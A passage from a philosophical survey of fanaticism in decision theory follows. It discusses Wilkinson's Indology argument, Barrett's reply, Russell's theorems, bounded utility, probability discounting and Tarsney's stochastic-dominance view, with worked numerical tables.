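The argument has a further gap if lotteries can be incomparable, as Wilkinson allows. If the agent thinks Safe is at least as good as Risky, the narrower principle and Background Independence imply that Safe + B is at least as good as Risky + B, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance. But if the agent thinks Safe and Risky are incomparable, the narrower principle doesn't apply. Tarsney's earlier theory, on which Stochastic Dominance is the only requirement for ranking lotteries, treats them as incomparable. It satisfies Background Independence and the narrower sure-thing principle without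 ranking Risky above Safe. So these principles don't establish fanaticism unless the agent can compare Risky and Safe. Tarsney's more recent *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends the view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

### Barrett's reply

Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) argues that Separability for Independent Options misses the reason people wanted separability, which was to make events they can't affect irrelevant to their choices, whether or not those events are correlated with the results. Such correlations may also be common. Facts about physics or human nature, or the existence of a god who rewards good behaviour, could influence both how well the ancient Egyptians lived and how our own actions turn out. In such cases, Wilkinson's principle would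 allow the Egyptians' welfare to affect our decisions.

The correlations don't block the derivation of fanaticism, which requires only one possible background that is independent. Barrett's stronger point is that if we accept the principle because unaffected events are irrelevant, the same reason applies to correlated backgrounds, where it conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Wilkinson's best answer is to use the narrower sure-thing principle, which is based on the sameness of the choices rather than on the irrelevance of everything the agent can't affect.

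Barrett prefers to follow the original motivation. He proposes Baseline Separability, which says that the ranking of the differences we can make doesn't depend on what would exist anyway. If H is already going to happen, adding H and adding T must then be equally good, even though Stochastic Dominance ranks T + H above H + H. He therefore leans towards applying dominance to the differences options make instead of to total value, though he grants that some will think this gives up too much. On that view, the Indology argument fails at its first step, because the agent compares Safe and Risky without B, and neither dominates the other.

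## What those who reject fanaticism can say

Anyone who rejects fanaticism but, unlike Barrett, applies Stochastic Dominance to total value must give up at least one of the other premises in Russell's Theorem 5: Negative Reflection, Background Independence or Compensation.

### Bounded utility

An agent who maximises the expectation of a bounded utility satisfies Negative Reflection, because no lottery can have infinite expected utility, and so avoids the Indology objection proper. Russell adds that Positive Reflection, together with other standard axioms of decision theory, leads to expected utility with a bounded scale. People who hold this view can therefore defend the bound without appealing to intuitions about tiny probabilities.

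In one of Russell's models, the agent adds up near and far value and applies a bounded function to the total. This violates Background Independence, as the earlier curve x/(x + 10) did. Suppose the curve continues below zero as x/(10 + |x|), so that it has a floor as well as a ceiling. Safe again saves one life, Risky has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and B is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 100. The table shows how much expected utility each option adds once the agent knows what the Indus Valley was worth.

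| Value of the Indus Valley | Added by Safe | Added by Risky |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00990 |
| 0 | 0.09091 | 0.00990 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

The agent prefers Safe if the valley was worth between about −15 and 100, and Risky otherwise. Before opening the envelope, they prefer Risky and know there is roughly a 30% chance that the contents will change their mind, which is how evidence normally works. The severe Egyptology objection still remains.

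Russell's other model has separate bounded scales for near and far value and adds the two utilities together. The Indus Valley then contributes the same amount to both options, so the model satisfies Background Independence and even unrestricted separability. But it violates Compensation, because once a distant region is close to its upper bound, no improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby. It also makes total utility depend on where people live. If a region with x happy lives has utility x/(x + 10), ten happy lives in each of two regions have a total utility of 1, but twenty in one region and none in the other have only 0.67. A totalist has to deny that location could make such a difference. The model also needs a fixed boundary between the regions, because if the boundary followed what each agent can affect, two agents could rank the same pair of worlds differently.

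### Fanaticism about harms

Some bounded scales satisfy both Background Independence and Compensation as long as nothing bad can happen. Russell's example gives n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n), so each further life halves the distance to a ceiling of 0. One sure life has a utility of −1/2, which is higher than the expected utility of a 50% chance of any number of lives. As with the curve 1 − e^(−x/10) earlier, adding lives elsewhere does not change the ranking.

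The problem arises when we extend the scale to suffering. The agent prefers one sure life to an even chance of none or two, and Background Independence requires the same caution however far down we shift the outcomes. The curve must therefore keep getting steeper below zero, without a lower bound. On Russell's formula, each additional unhappy life doubles the disutility. A one-in-a-million risk of 30 unhappy lives is then worse than ten unhappy lives for certain, whereas someone maximising expected value would prefer the risk to the certain ten unless it involved more than ten million lives. This is negative fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough harm is worse than a modest harm for certain.

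Russell's Theorem 7 generalises the example. It keeps Background Independence and Compensation, in both directions, and adds three assumptions:

- Stochastic Equivalence: options that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are equally good.
- Russell's Sure Thing Principle: if two options are equally good given that an event doesn't happen, their overall ranking matches their ranking given that it does.
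- Simple Comparability: an even chance of a good or a bad outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a neutral outcome.

Together these imply that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true. Suppose negative fanaticism is false. Russell shows that there is then some loss, say 100, for which an even chance of any greater loss is no worse than losing 100 for certain. Adding 100 to every outcome, we find that an even chance of winning 100 is enough to offset an even chance of any loss. In particular, the agent should regard an even bet to win or lose 100 as at least as good as no bet.

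Positive fanaticism follows from repeating two steps. Adding 100 to both sides of that comparison makes an even chance of 200 at least as good as a sure 100. If we then replace the win of 100 in the original bet with this even chance of 200, and set aside the cases in which nothing changes, we get a 1/3 chance of winning 200 and a 2/3 chance of losing 100, which must still be at least as good as no bet. Adding 100 again makes a 1/3 chance of 300 at least as good as a sure 100. The next round gives a 1/4 chance of 400, and further rounds make the chance as small as we like.

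Unlike Theorem 5, this argument uses only questions with finitely many answers, so the St Petersburg lotteries don't undermine it. But it doesn't establish which kind of fanaticism is true, so someone who objects only to gambling on enormous goods could accept its premises and be fanatical about harms.

Another weakness of bounded views, which Kosonen points out, is that they still permit verdicts that seem fanatical if the ceiling is high enough. On the curve x/(x + 10¹²), for example, saving one life for sure has a utility of about one trillionth, while a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize has an expected utility about a thousand times as high.

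### Ignoring small probabilities

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Bradley Monton, who defends the idea today, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Whether it respects Stochastic Dominance depends on what the agent ignores.

The simplest rule ignores every outcome whose probability is below a fixed threshold. This rule is unworkable when the past is uncertain. In the version of B with whole-number values, whose probabilities halve with every 250 units of distance from zero, even the most likely value has a probability of 0.14%. An agent who refuses Risky because they ignore chances of 1% or less would have to ignore every possible value of the past, and would have nothing left to compare.

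A more careful agent might ignore only outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one. If they group outcomes by total value, B prevents them from ignoring Risky's prize alone, because a total of 1,000 could come from winning the gamble after a worthless history or from losing it after a history worth 1,000. If they instead group outcomes by state of the world, they can ignore every state in which Risky wins. They then prefer Safe whether or not they know the value of the Indus Valley, but they violate Stochastic Dominance. Both rules also depend heavily on how finely the agent divides the possibilities, since small differences can split one likely outcome into millions of unlikely ones.

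Tarsney considers tail discounting more promising. The agent ignores the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some total probability, and maximises expected value over the rest. Beckstead and Thomas show how to reconcile this with Stochastic Dominance by using the ignored tails to break ties. Suppose the agent ignores the top and bottom 2%. If they know what the Indus Valley was worth, they choose Safe whatever that value is, because Risky's 1% chance of winning falls entirely within the top tail. But if they are uncertain about the value in the right way, Risky + B stochastically dominates Safe + B, so they must choose Risky.

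Tail discounting therefore violates Negative Reflection, so the Indology objection applies directly to it. Tail discounting is the version of discounting that fits best with Stochastic Dominance, but it is also the most vulnerable to Wilkinson's argument.

Discounting has other problems that don't depend on the remote past. An agent who ignores a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster every day for ten years has about a 97% chance of suffering it. Russell notes that these theories also violate the Sure Thing Principle, so free information can make an agent worse off even in simple cases.

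Kosonen has studied such views, mostly as a critic. Her essay lists her doctoral thesis and her 2024 paper *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* among the criticisms of discounting. She also describes a related view on which agents maximise expected utility after taking account of everything they know. If you know that Risky will fail, you no longer count its chance of success, and Risky + B no longer dominates anything. But someone who assigns a gamble a 1% chance of success may not know that it will fail, as this reply requires.

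### Stochastic Dominance as the only requirement

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney defends the view that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no alternative stochastically dominates it. With nothing in the background, this view lets the agent choose either Safe or Risky. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because it makes the long shot neither better nor worse than the sure thing.

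The view violates Negative Reflection, since Risky is better than Safe only while the value of the Indus Valley is unknown. But the sealed envelope is less of a problem for this view than for someone who prefers Safe. The agent must choose Risky before reading the contents and may stay with it afterwards, so they never have to reverse their choice. The view also satisfies Positive Reflection, because if one option is at least as likely as another, given each answer, to reach every level of value, it is at least as likely to do so overall.

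Tarsney defends the remaining dependence on background uncertainty with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah makes a single choice between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. It seems he may choose either. But if a box will then add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000, the safe option no longer guarantees at least 100 happy years, which was the reason for choosing it. The gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least any given number of years. For 100 years, the chance is 50.2% with the gamble and 50.0% with the safe option. Tarsney concludes that the box gives Methuselah a decisive reason to gamble, and that for a utilitarian it makes no difference if the uncertain welfare belongs to strangers in another galaxy.

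This explains well why background uncertainty matters to someone who cares about totals. It is less effective against Wilkinson's complaint that Methuselah knows this decisive reason will disappear as soon as the box opens, whatever number is inside.

The table compares these views with a fanaticism based on expected value and Stochastic Dominance.

| View | Negative Reflection | Background Independence | Compensation |
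|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function of total value | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Separate bounded scales | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Tail discounting | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Stochastic Dominance alone | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Fanaticism | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |

### Kosonen's assessment

Kosonen finds the debate inconclusive. In the first half of her essay, she derives fanaticism from several sets of plausible principles, including Wilkinson's. In the second half, she explains why many of those principles conflict with one another or with fanaticism itself.

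Kosonen also turns the St Petersburg problem into a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have had for free. Once a fanatic learns the result of the St Petersburg lottery Y, they will pay $100 to exchange it for lottery X. Since they can foresee this, they will pay $50 now to rule out the exchange, although they could keep Y for free by declining every offer. Kosonen adds that the alternatives to fanaticism also have serious problems, including money pumps and violations of separability. She leaves open whether infinite cases like this one should affect our view of finite ones.

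Kosonen's illustration of the argument from Negative Reflection contains a mistake. It uses a background on a distant planet that is correlated with the gamble. The planet has no happy lives in exactly the cases where Risky succeeds, and at least one in all others. Learning what happened there would therefore reveal whether Risky will succeed, a problem that an independent background avoids. Kosonen says in a note that Wilkinson uses a different case and that she chose her own for simplicity. Wilkinson's background is independent of the gamble, as is the one in Russell's proof, so the mistake doesn't affect the original argument.

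### How uncertain we really are

The real Indus Valley contained a limited number of people living limited lives, so its value has a worst case. Uncertainty about the valley alone therefore can't make Risky dominate Safe. Wilkinson's objection requires only that an agent with wider uncertainty be possible. But whether people who reject fanaticism must actually take long shots depends on how uncertain they should be about the value of the whole universe.

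Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is very wide. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, along with perhaps more than 10²¹ other vertebrates, and we don't know if their average welfare was positive or negative. We know even less about how many other planets have inhabitants and how well they live. We are also uncertain about the results of many other people's choices. He concludes that the middle half of our probability distribution must span at least about 10⁹ lives, and perhaps far more.

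The distribution must also have heavy enough tails. Tarsney argues that thin tails would require absurd confidence, such as that one enormous total is vastly more probable than a total one unit larger. He also cites a prior that cosmologists use for the size of a finite universe. On this prior, the probability that the universe exceeds a given size falls by a factor of only about 4.6 each time that size increases tenfold. Anyone unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates, and the candidate with the heaviest tails will dominate that average at the extremes.

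As a rough rule, a long shot with an enormous prize can dominate a sure good only if its probability is above the size of the sure good divided by this spread. A spread of 10⁹ lives gives the following thresholds:

| Sure good | Smallest chance that can dominate it |
|---|---|
| 1 life | About 1 in a billion |
| 10 lives | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 lives | About 1 in a million |

Wilkinson warned that rejecting fanaticism may not spare people the choices they object to. If Tarsney's estimate is right, Wilkinson's warning applies to many actual choices. A totalist who accepts Stochastic Dominance may have to let someone die for a few-in-a-billion chance of saving an enormous number of people, whatever they think of fanaticism. Tarsney would see this as a better argument for taking such gambles, rather than as an objection to Stochastic Dominance.

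But rejecting fanaticism still makes a difference below the threshold, where Dyson's Wager lies. Tarsney thinks it plausible that people may refuse to give up 100 sure lives for a 10⁻³⁰ reduction in the risk of human extinction, even if the future could contain 10⁵² lives.

The estimate also assumes that the background is independent of the gamble. This is doubtful for some real choices, since facts about which creatures are conscious affect both the value of the universe and the value of helping those creatures. The argument would then have to rely on the uncertainty that remains once those facts are settled. Tarsney also sets aside the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case its total value may not be well defined.

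### Denying fanaticism without requiring its opposite

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* formulates fanaticism as the view that, for any sure good, rationality requires us to prefer some long shot to it. Anti-fanaticism is the view that rationality sometimes requires us to prefer the sure good, however large the long shot's prize. Someone can deny both and hold that either preference is permissible, or that we needn't have a preference.

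Tarsney argues that anti-fanatics should worry about small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. A voter slightly raises a candidate's chances from somewhere in the middle, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory, and reducing the risk of extinction works the same way. A thorough anti-fanatic must therefore prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the starting probabilities.

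This leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and an agent always prefers one extra unit of value in every outcome to a probability shift of 1/3 or less.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B* | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each move down the table adds one unit in every state, then subtracts four from one state. The agent prefers B* to A, C to B* and D to C, yet D is certain to be worse than A. A threshold of one in a million would still produce a cycle, with about a million steps. To avoid the cycle, someone who rejects fanaticism would have to deny that an option certain to turn out better is preferable, or hold that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it.

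The familiar non-fanatical theories avoid the cycle because they are more favorable to long shots than they appear. Tail discounting treats a reduction in extinction risk from 50% to slightly below 50% just as expected value does. Bounded utility can give a small shift in probability even more weight than expected value does. Suppose utility is x/(x + 10), and a world has a 99.99% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 0.01% chance of being worth nothing. Removing the risk adds only 0.1 to expected value, a tenth as much as adding one unit whichever outcome occurs, but it adds about five times as much expected utility as the extra unit.

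Tarsney recommends a version of the middle position that allows incomplete preferences to people who dislike fanaticism. An agent with no prior preference among most of the options in the table could trade A for B* and B* for C, treating each choice as settling how those options compare. They would then refuse D, because they rank A above D and now rank C at least as high as A. Tarsney takes a similar position in the 2026 paper *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*.

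Wilkinson's argument still applies to this position, since it needs only the claim that Risky is no better than Safe. The position also relies on Stochastic Dominance for agents with gaps in their preferences, and the puzzle about the hike and the show has led some philosophers to reject the principle for such agents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this dispute in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.
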